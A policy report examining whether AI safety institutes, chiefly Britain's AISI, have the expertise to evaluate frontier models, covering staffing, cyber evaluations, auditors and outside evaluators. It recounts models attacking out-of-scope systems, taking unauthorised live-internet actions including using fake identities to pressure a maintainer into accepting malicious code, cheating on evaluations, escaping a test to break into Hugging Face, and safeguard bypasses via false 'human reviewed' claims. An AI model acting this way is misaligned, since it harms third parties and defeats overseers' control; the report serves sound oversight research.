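A government could show that it can keep its experts by publishing a few figures: the number of technical staff at the start and end of each year, how many joined and left, and how long the leavers had stayed. If it also published where they went, in broad groups such as developers, universities and other parts of government, readers could see whether the pay gap was drawing staff away.

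DSIT published staff numbers and payroll costs every month, but for the department as a whole, according to a DSIT notice about its figures for February 2026. An institute with 100 technical staff could lose a third of them without much effect on those totals. The institute's move to another department will also make the figures harder to follow into 2027.

Requests under the Freedom of Information Act have been of limited use. When someone asked how many temporary staff and contractors DSIT had, the department withheld the numbers because it intended to publish them later, a reason the Act allows. That request, too, covered the whole department. A better one would ask only how many of the institute's technical staff leave each year.

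MPs could also ask for staffing figures, and a select committee is one of the few bodies that can press for them in public. The Business and Trade Committee had trouble arranging a date with the institute in September 2026 because the one it was offered fell in a parliamentary recess. The committee's chair complained that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. The scheduling dispute does not prove that the institute is secretive, since a busy institute has other work to do.

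Institutes have good reason not to publish a table of leavers by team, which would identify individuals in a team of five and could show a hostile government which specialism was short of people. A single annual total for a staff of 100 would do neither. The NRC, which also handles security-sensitive work, publishes its retirements and resignations, so outsiders could see in 2026 that it was losing people much faster than it replaced them.

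Even a good turnover figure would not show which posts depend on one person. The institute could identify these privately, using the kind of vulnerability assessment that ONR expects from nuclear licensees, and tell Parliament how many had no trained successor without naming the posts.

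## What the institutes' model evaluations show about their competence

An institute's published evaluations show, at least in part, whether its experts do good work, which pay bands and turnover figures cannot. Most of these evaluations come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes its tests in enough detail for outsiders to find flaws in them.

### How a pre-release evaluation runs

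A pre-release evaluation begins when a developer agrees to let the AI Security Institute (AISI) use an unreleased model. AISI said in 2024 that it concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. For some tests, it turns off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public product to find out what the underlying model can do.

AISI then chooses from tests it has already built. According to the institute, these cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and effects on society, and the first set took thousands of hours of staff time. In a typical cyber test, the model controls a computer and receives a goal, such as finding a protected file. It works without human help until it succeeds or reaches its limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Staff repeat the test because the same model may succeed on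 one attempt and fail on the next.

The time available for testing depends largely on the developer's launch date, and this limit matters more as models work for longer. In AISI's hardest cyber test of 2026, the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Ten such runs would take almost 18 days one after another. AISI can run several at once, but if it notices a set-up mistake on the second day, it could still lose much of the time before launch.

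The developer sees the results and can include them in the model's system card, the document describing its own and others' tests. AISI may publish its own account later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's system card on 3 September 2026, and AISI published its account on 28 September. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had been on sale for about two weeks when AISI published its results, although AISI had tested a pre-release version and had already briefed the Prime Minister, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A company deciding whether to buy a model in its first week on sale may therefore have only the developer's summary of the institute's findings.

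### A simulated attack in 32 steps

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model had finished before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Counting steps is a much better test than pass or fail because it can show progress among models that never finish.

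Ten attempts are still very few. A model that finishes 3 out of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on this network as two completions in ten. AISI's figure a few weeks later was three, a difference too small to be evidence of anything about the model.

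AISI was careful about what it concluded. The simulated network had no defenders, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the office network, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment. An evaluator who did not understand the test could easily have reported that industrial systems were safe.

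### A result that contradicted the developer's

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it a security test in a simulation to see whether it would attack software outside the permitted targets. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity.

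OpenAI's own test had ranked its two newest models in the opposite order to AISI's. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time" in OpenAI's test, compared with 0% for Astra. Both results may be correct, since the tests were different. But the comparison is good evidence that AISI reaches its own judgement, because an institute that only repeated OpenAI's test would have reported that Astra was better behaved.

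AISI also followed up its first result by rewriting the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. It often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. A human supervisor might have refused, so the simulation may overstate how often Astra would attack out-of-scope systems under supervision. AISI considered the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

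OpenAI described these findings in the system card but left them out of the launch announcement, according to Socket. OpenAI released the model with its standard safeguards, which AISI says are designed to block this behaviour. AISI could not have made OpenAI delay the release or give the findings more prominence.

### Weaknesses that a developer fixed

AISI's staff also try to break through developers' safeguards. The time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

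This measure depends on the testers' skill. A less skilled team at an institute would take longer to find a jailbreak, or give up, and would therefore tend to report that the developer's safeguards were stronger than they are.

In 2025, Anthropic let the British and American institutes attack prototypes of the classifiers that screen its models' conversations for dangerous content. By Anthropic's account, published that September, the testers got past an early version by adding false claims that a human had already reviewed the exchange, and Anthropic fixed the flaw. They also found a way to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic redesigned part of the safeguards because blocking that one disguise would not have stopped similar ones.

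This is close to what happens when a nuclear licensee's engineer challenges a contractor's calculation and the contractor has to redo it. Anthropic's account is fairly credible because, although the company had an interest in looking responsive, it was also admitting that outsiders had beaten its safeguards. The main difference from the nuclear case is that Anthropic itself decided when the repair was good enough.

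### The American record

AISI lists three joint evaluations with its American counterpart: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The American team tested o1 on 40 public cybersecurity challenges. The model solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison, a difference of four challenges.

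Public challenges take few resources to use and let other researchers check the result, but a model's training data may include solutions to them. The o1 evaluation therefore shows that the American centre could run a sound basic test, but provides little evidence about whether it could design a difficult one.

The two institutes found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading American closed models in cyber capability. They did not need its developer's permission to test it, because it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The evaluation shows that the American centre could still do useful technical work with its partner in mid-2026. The centre has since stopped publishing reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether that is still true.

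### The July 2026 runs

The strongest evidence against AISI's competence comes from one of its own tests. In July 2026 it ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. In 10 of the runs, models took unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

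In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's human maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

Both Sol actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5. That is nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%, compared with one of Sol's 35. These rates are not very reliable because one run left accounts and messages online that models in later runs found and used.

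AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. OpenAI says the instructions listed the simulated networks the models could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But AISI had not told the models to avoid using the open internet against others or deceiving people. Some of the instructions contained errors, which led the models to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its intended limits. Those errors don't fully explain the behaviour, because models also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

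AISI was slow to notice the activity, which began on Saturday 25 July. Its security team spotted it the following Tuesday through general monitoring of data leaving AISI's systems. Nobody was watching the evaluation itself. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

As with the accident inquiries, one question is whether AISI could have foreseen the danger, and it had a good deal of warning. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, AISI reported in a post that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models, had also disclosed a break-in by AI agents that month. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its own cyber tests. Cheating inside a simulation is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but it shows that a model may ignore the limits its testers had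 in mind. AISI says that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement "quickly enough".

AISI had the expertise to discover what the models could do but did not apply it to the safety of its own test. A nuclear inspector would call this a failure of supervision, but would also ask whether the organisation found the problem itself and learned from it. AISI does much better on this. It published an account of the incident, warned the people affected and arranged an outside review. It also seems to have built a test based on the incident within about five weeks, since the simulated attacks in the GPT-6 Astra evaluation closely resemble what Mythos 5 did in July.

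AISI planned tighter network controls, live monitoring and extra checks that each task is solvable. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra later in the year "with the internet off", according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

### How quickly the tests stop being useful

A test stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all pass it. AISI's cyber tests have been reaching this point faster than the institute can comfortably replace them.

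| Test | Last known failure by the best models | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level tasks on single skills | No model could complete one before April 2025 | Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | No model had finished before April 2026 | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version 6 of 10 by May |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview failed in April 2026 | The newer version finished 3 of 10 attempts by May |
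| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 attempts |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 Mythos Preview was also completing the six longest tasks in AISI's collection of narrower cyber tests every time. AISI estimated that each would take a human expert at least eight hours. To keep scores below the maximum, it limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allowed on the simulated networks. The limit makes old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do. Without it, AISI could no longer calculate how long a task the best models can handle.

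AISI had written in April that simulations without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and it built a series of harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The hardest, Zero Energy, has up-to-date protections and, unlike The Last Ones, no route planted for the attacker to find.

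The Zero Energy cybersecurity test took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in all 11 of the runs it completed.

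A simple calculation shows how hard it is to aim a test correctly. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months. If a test takes *b* months to build and should then last *u* months, its tasks have to be

2^((*b* + *u*)/*d*)

times as long as the ones models can handle when work on it begins. In November 2025, AISI estimated *d* at 8 months. A test that takes five months to build and should last another six would then need tasks about 2.6 times as long. By February 2026, AISI had revised *d* to 4.7 months, which raises the figure to about 5.1. A test built on the earlier estimate would be too easy about six weeks after it was finished.

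This calculation is simplified. A longer task is not always harder, and AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did better than even the faster trend predicted. Still, the calculation shows that if the rate of progress is misjudged even modestly, most of a test's useful life can pass before anyone runs it.

In the Zero Energy tests, a configuration error in a router let the models reach parts of the network that AISI had meant to protect, although they still had no passwords. AISI had built the simulation with help from an American security company, SpecterOps, and the NCSC had helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security. AISI does not appear to have caught the error before the tests began, so nobody can say how much longer Zero Energy would have lasted without it. The next version will test models from both outside and inside the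 network.

Two evaluations in 2026 have now had significant set-up errors, counting the one with faulty instructions in July. AISI disclosed both, and complicated simulations will always contain some mistakes. But an institute that builds tests quickly to keep up with new models has less time to find them, and its staff may be under more pressure to hurry next time.

A test that the best models always pass can still be useful. Zero Energy distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed, from the two Astra models. It also showed that the median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's older tests remain useful for open-weight models, which are several months behind. The NCSC used the Zero Energy result to advise organisations that their cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

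A saturated test cannot show that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. The template AISI published in November 2024 for this kind of "inability" argument depends on having a test that the model fails. AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". For these models, any argument for safety in cyber matters has to rest on safeguards, monitoring and access controls, which are harder to test.

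On balance, AISI has only just kept pace with what the best models can do. It measured two large jumps in cyber capability in 2026, one in April and one with the Astra models, and reported both quickly. It has been worse at predicting how soon the next jump would come.

### AISI's work against the five abilities

AISI is not a buyer in ONR's sense when it examines a developer's model, but it is one when a company such as SpecterOps helps build its simulations. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building the simulations used in AISI's earlier research. The table therefore has separate assessments for AISI's own tests and its work on developers' safety.

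| Ability | AISI's own tests | Developers' safety work |
|---|---|---|
| See what work is needed | Good on when tests would become too easy, late on internet access | Has set out the practices it thinks companies most urgently need |
| Specify it | Detailed designs, with errors in two major tests | Has published templates for parts of a safety case |
| Set suitable standards | Tightened its own rules after July | Has published guidance, but apparently no binding standard |
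| Supervise it | Poor in July, apparently better since | Tests some companies' internal monitoring with their agreement |
| Review, evaluate and accept | Reports its own errors openly | Strong on models and safeguards, with no known decision on a complete safety case |

AISI's results are weakest on standards. The companies' Seoul commitments, which it helped write, were voluntary. In October 2026 it published its view of good technical practice and said it would work with industry and others to develop it. That may eventually lead to a standard, though not one AISI could enforce.

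The closest thing to a pass mark was OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. AISI's researchers said the Zero Energy results supported the conclusion that both Astra models met it, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). AISI supplied good evidence, but OpenAI had written the threshold and decided what should follow from crossing it.

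There is also no public sign that AISI has reviewed a developer's complete safety case, let alone refused one. Its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes a plan to sketch safety cases for future models, safety case templates, and an example safety case for misuse safeguards. No verdict on a developer's actual safety case is mentioned in the titles or summaries. AISI could have reviewed some in confidence, but a refusal that delayed a major release would probably have been hard to keep secret.

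Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute started a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived in April 2024 and later split it into several teams. He attributes the split to differences between the risks. Companies already have defences against people who want help making biological weapons, and they broadly agree on what the threat is, so a team can try to break those defences. Experts disagree, however, about how plausible the risk of losing control of an AI system is. No developer had measures to contain such a system when AISI began studying them, so its researchers had to invent defences and then attack them.

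Irving's explanation is convincing, because a team cannot review a complete safety argument that nobody has written, and specialists probably learn more by working on the parts. But a safety case can also fail where its parts depend on each other. One team may find that a model's safeguards are adequate provided that somebody monitors how people use it, while another finds that the monitoring works only if the safeguards stop most attempts at misuse. Somebody has to read both findings together, which in a nuclear company is partly the design authority's job. At AISI, Irving may have done much of this work before he left.

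The work on containing AI systems has since become more like ordinary safety review. Irving reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now monitor their AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour, and in July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking companies' internal monitors. AISI may be able to review a complete safety case within a few years, if a developer gives it one.

### What voluntary access hides

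AISI advertises "priority access to top models", but developers choose whether to grant it, so AISI's publications alone don't show which models it asked to test but could not. If AISI has published nothing about a model, it may have found no problem, may still be working on it, or may never have had access.

It is also hard to be sure that the version AISI tested behaves like the one on sale. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first and solved Cooling Tower, which the first had failed. Each version had ten attempts, so some of that difference may be luck, but AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards. That is a fair point, but it also means that the results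 are for a version customers cannot buy.

Voluntary access makes AISI's competence harder to judge. A developer may fix a weakness because AISI's evidence was overwhelming or because the developer was keen to cooperate. When AISI does not object to a release, its experts may have been satisfied, or they may have seen no use in objecting. A regulator would have to defend its refusals on technical grounds, perhaps in court, which would help to separate these explanations.

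The institutes have mostly tested companies that agreed to help them. The Boeing case showed how much harder the work becomes when a company withholds a crucial test result, and none of the published evaluations shows how AISI would do against a developer that did the same. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are a partial exception, because an institute can test them without the developer's permission. But the institute still cannot make the developer hand over its internal test results or explain how it trained the model.

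## How far outside expertise can replace in-house expertise

AISI already buys some of its expertise, for example from the security company that helped build its simulations. A government that cannot recruit enough specialists could go much further and rely on non-profit evaluators, private auditors, staff on loan from industry or AI tools. The argument against relying on them completely has three premises and a conclusion:

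1. A regulator must be able to reject a false claim about safety.
2. If it borrows the expertise to do this, it must judge the advice it receives.
3. Judging the advice takes some knowledge of the subject.
4. The regulator therefore cannot borrow all of its expertise.

Someone on a regulator's own staff eventually has to decide whom to believe, even if the regulator hires one adviser to check another. The same applies to an institute that cannot refuse approval, because it must at least be able to tell ministers or the public that a claim is false.

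The claim that judging advice takes knowledge is easier to doubt, since patients choose surgeons by their records and judges decide cases after hearing rival expert witnesses. Track records are a poor guide to rare disasters, though. If an unsafe approval leads to an accident one time in a hundred, an adviser who wrongly approves ten systems still has about a 90% chance of a clean record. Rival advisers are more useful because their disagreements show a regulator where to look. But they may agree only because both made the same mistake or, as with the Nimrod, because one never read the other's reports.

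The argument therefore holds, but it does not show how much a regulator has to know or whether its staff must be able to do the work they judge.

### Whether people can judge work they do not do

In *Expertise Revisited I*, the sociologists of science Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do expert work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss and understand that work as specialists do. People can acquire interactional expertise by talking with specialists for years. Collins and Evans claim that it can be as good a basis for technical judgements as a practitioner's own understanding, and that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects depend on it.

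Their best example is an argument in 2000 between Collins, who is not a physicist, and Barry Barish, who directed a project to build four-kilometre gravitational-wave detectors. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the necessary level, so all that remained was to scale it up. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the configuration that the large detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could add new noise, though only of a kind he considered an engineering problem. Collins could not have built either machine, but his question was much like asking whether a test of one standby pump is evidence about another.

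After nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins later passed as one in front of a panel of judges. The organisers had banned mathematical questions, which a safety case reviewer could not avoid. A reviewer in Physics World objected that a physicist from a different field would referee a paper better than a sociologist who had only learned to talk like a specialist. That seems right, and it suggests that a regulator should prefer people who have done similar work, even if they have never done the exact analysis under review.

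Collins did not think he should have overruled Barish, but he suggested that interactional expertise might count for more when public health was at stake. A regulator is in an easier position than Collins was. It can ask a developer for the missing test and withhold its approval or endorsement until it sees the result, without having to prove the developer wrong.

This kind of expertise may not last. Collins and Evans think it would "atrophy" without regular contact with people who do the work, although they say the idea still needs testing. They also point out that outsiders cannot tell which published papers the specialists ignore, so reading is not enough. They warn against experts whose knowledge is out of date, such as the eminent scientists who contributed to South Africa's decision to withhold antiretroviral drugs from pregnant women.

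AI evaluators could fall behind quickly. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year. An evaluator who spent a year only reading other people's reports would be judging models very different from those she had worked with. She could catch up by talking to specialists, but most of them work for developers. Running some tests herself would be better because it depends less on the developers' goodwill.

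### How many people a public body needs

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes in fields including aviation, medical software and accounting. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need deep access to a model and concern critical risks. Private auditors could do simpler model tests and check companies' governance and security, under public oversight.

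They also estimated how many auditing staff a public body would need in a country with an AI industry the size of America's, which they put at $25 billion in annual revenue. For each field, they divided the number of American auditing staff by the industry's revenue in billions of dollars, then multiplied by 25. Aviation, for example, has about 1,820 staff for a $63 billion industry. That is 29 per billion dollars, which gives a little over 720 staff for AI.

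| American regime | Auditing staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | About 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body would need hundreds of staff if the risks are as critical as those in nuclear power or aviation. They call their figures rough. The figures depend on industry revenue, which is a weak guide to workload. If revenue quadrupled, the aviation figure would rise to about 2,900 staff, even if the same few companies released no more models. The nuclear figure is even less reliable, because it is scaled up more than 40-fold from a group of about 40 people.

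Their estimates for individual tasks are more useful. For each of four demanding kinds of model test, they expected a public body to need 10 to 100 people for a month within a few years, if the risks proved critical. Judging all the evidence on a model would take only 3 to 20 people for a month. On the high estimates, 20 experts could judge a dozen models a year, but running the tests would take hundreds of people. A government therefore saves the most staff by borrowing testers, and can keep the judging in-house with a team much smaller than AISI's. But if those 20 experts never ran a test, they would gradually lose the expertise they were hired for, so some should take turns as testers.

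The study describes what regulators do but doesn't measure how well it works. Its examples of heavy public involvement include aviation, yet Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX.

### Non-profit evaluators

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has shown that a few outsiders can contribute a lot. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

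The investigators checked whether the data they received was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported gaps, OpenAI provided a much fuller set. They then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. A regulator could use the same check on any dataset from a company.

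The terms of the investigation were narrower than a regulator would want. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would work. The investigators could not query the main model involved. Apart from the general scope and terms of the work, OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR could, however, say whether important information was missing.

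METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its more serious conflict of interest concerned future access. METR wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting, although it stood by its conclusions. Any evaluator that needs a developer's invitation has this conflict, even if the developer pays it little or nothing.

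A regulator could learn a great deal about how the agents behaved from such a report, but would need its own experts to notice that nobody had independently checked the repairs. METR has said that a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A government could arrange one by giving a non-profit a legal right of access and letting it publish without the developer's approval. The government would still depend on a few people who may be busy when the next incident happens.

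### Private auditors

Private firms could provide more evaluators, and they don't have to follow civil service pay rules. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed that governments set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and require the companies to buy regulatory services from private providers. They argued that competition would attract money and talent to regulation. In a later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments should adopt such markets quickly, though they accept that these will not work in all circumstances.

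The proposal reduces the number of experts a government needs, but the remaining experts' work is hard. If the required outcome is that a model must not significantly help anyone build a biological weapon, the government has to decide what "significantly" means and find out whether a private provider's tests can detect that much help. An official who cannot do this would have to judge the providers by their paperwork. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats the proposal as one possible structure in a range from complete self-governance to government mandates with punitive enforcement. Arrangements that depend more on enforcement require the government to be better able to defend its own view of the evidence.

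California adopted a much weaker version in September 2026, SB 813, which does not require developers to hire an outside verifier. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", including criteria on technical expertise and conflicts of interest, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and the agency must have procedures for suspending or removing organizations that fall short.

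Somebody at the agency will have to tell a good method from a bad one. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final law does not create one. The agency must set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the law does not require it to employ any experts of its own, so California may end up relying on outside experts to decide which experts to trust.

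On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure is as much as the whole budget of the federal centre that tests AI models.

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor with demonstrated technical expertise every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also requires checks for conflicts of interest and publication of the audit report, and neither California nor New York makes such audits compulsory, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted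 documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The Illinois audit covers compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, which are developers' own accounts of how they manage severe risks, according to DLA Piper (2026). An auditor could correctly report that a developer had fully followed a weak framework. To judge the framework itself inadequate, the state would need someone who understood the risks well enough to write a better one.

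Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that pay them. California bans the organisations it designates from accepting fees that depend on the result, which removes the most direct incentive. But a developer that dislikes a report can choose another auditor next year. Stein and colleagues found in the auditing literature that auditors chosen by the company tend to be lenient so that the company will hire them again. They suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise. If the regulator makes the appointments, a strict auditor doesn't lose work, but the regulator needs to know what each auditor is good at.

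Private auditors would also recruit from the same small group of people as the institutes and developers. Hadfield and Clark answer that a market draws in more people, which is plausible over ten years but much less so over two. Competition may even waste scarce skills at first. If five auditing firms each employ an expert on biological weapons, five people do work that one institute might do with two.

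### Embedded evaluators and secondees

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer but does not answer to it. She can see models the company uses internally and has not released, and talk to the engineers every day. METR's visit was a short version of this. Its investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had assembled the datasets. An evaluator who stayed for a year could notice a risky training method before it led to an incident.

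Daily contact with a company can also lead people to accept its assumptions. The NRC has long stationed its own employees at nuclear plants as resident inspectors, and it limits how long each can stay at one site. By contrast, the people who checked work at Boeing for the aviation regulator were Boeing employees, and many felt under pressure. An embedded evaluator is therefore a good substitute only if the developer can't dismiss her or edit her reports. The regulator also needs experts at its own office who can question her conclusions and notice if her reports become less critical.

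A secondee from an AI developer works at the institute for a fixed period and brings up-to-date knowledge of how companies train and monitor models, which is hard to get any other way.

ONR lets a nuclear licensee rely on staff seconded from its parent company, but this is a poor precedent for an AI institute that borrows staff from a developer. The licensee and its parent are on the same side, whereas the institute examines the developer's models. The institute could keep a secondee away from her employer's models, but rival developers might refuse to let her see their unreleased ones. She may therefore be most useful for designing tests and teaching colleagues. Permanent staff still have to check that her tests do not happen to favour her employer, and to learn what she knows before she leaves.

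### AI tools

AI agents already do part of the reviewing. METR could not have read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so it gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

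The model METR used for its analysis created a further problem, because OpenAI had built it and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running it. METR found no case of its analysis agents lying, but was not confident it would have noticed. A regulator could run a second developer's model on the same transcripts and examine where the two models disagree, although both may miss the same things.

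How much an institute can trust such tools depends on the people who check them. Suppose a share *e* of an AI tool's findings are wrong, a human checks *n* of them at random, and she recognises an error with probability *r* when she sees one. Her chance of catching at least one error is

1 − (1 − *er*)^*n*.

The table shows this chance for 100 checks.

| Share of findings that are wrong | Recognises every error | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
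|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 63% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 22% | 5% |

If 2% of findings were wrong, an expert would probably discover that the tool was unreliable, but a novice probably would not. Neither is likely to catch rare errors by checking 100 findings, and even one rare error could matter. The formula also treats mistakes as independent, but an AI tool may make the same mistake in every transcript.

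AI tools are therefore much better at saving reading time than at replacing judgement. They may also make officials overconfident. Collins and Evans observe that a clear explanation of science can make readers think they understand it when they do not, and AI tools can produce as many clear explanations as officials ask for.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Reactors change slowly enough that an engineer who learned about standby pumps ten years ago can still ask good questions about them, so a nuclear regulator gains a lot from keeping people for a whole career. An AI institute gains less from long service because AI changes faster. It needs a permanent core of staff who remember past tests and can judge advice, but it should probably exchange more staff with outside organisations than a nuclear regulator would.

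A nuclear licensee also has to show the regulator its safety case, whereas AISI sees only what developers agree to share. In-house experts cannot make up for that lack of access. Under the Illinois law, a private auditor will have a stronger right to see a developer's documents than AISI has now. A similar right might help AISI more than another 50 evaluators would. The EU AI Office can already demand information, so it would gain more from the extra evaluators.

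Nuclear regulators can also charge the industry when its plans create more work. AISI's work grows when developers release more models, but ministers decide its budget. Stein and colleagues recommend funding institutes and external auditors through a mix of public money and industry fees. If five developers split AISI's budget of about £66 million a year equally, each would pay roughly £13 million. Fees would not lift the limits on civil service pay, and an institute that needs developers' permission to test their models is in a weak position to charge them.
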